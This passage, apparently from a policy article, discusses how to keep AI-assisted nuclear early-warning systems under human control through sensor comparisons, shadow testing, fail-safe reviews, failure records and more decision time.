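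The president also has to hear the comparison. It takes a few seconds to say, "The satellites report 200 missiles, but the radars should have detected them two minutes ago and have not." This gives the president a reason to wait that a combined confidence score would hide.

Testing before a crisis would catch other faults. Crews could run new software alongside the existing system for years, without acting on its output, to learn how often it raises false alarms. They could also use computers disconnected from the live system to test it on past false alarms and simulated attacks. None of these tests can establish how many real attacks the software would miss, so a new filter should be able to mark an alarm as doubtful but not delete it.

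Williams proposes nuclear fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. A government would at least learn from them where its nuclear systems depend on AI. She acknowledges that reviewers have traditionally assumed that a technology can be adequately tested, which may not be true of AI.

The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that AI systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses, an inexpensive improvement on 1980, when NORAD had no such record of its computer faults.

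A group of Nobel laureates has asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time "for determining the reliability of information received". Their declaration, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, also asks that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second person could restrain a reckless leader, but would be a poor check on a false warning if both relied on the same data.

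More time is useful if new evidence can arrive in that time, such as a radar detection or the lack of one. Faster software can save only a few minutes, because it does not change how long a missile takes to arrive. Leaders gain far more time if they do not have to launch before the missiles land, which requires submarines or other forces that could survive an attack and still receive orders. By waiting, leaders would risk losing some land-based missiles, and perhaps their own lives, but they would not have to start a nuclear war based on a computer's assessment.
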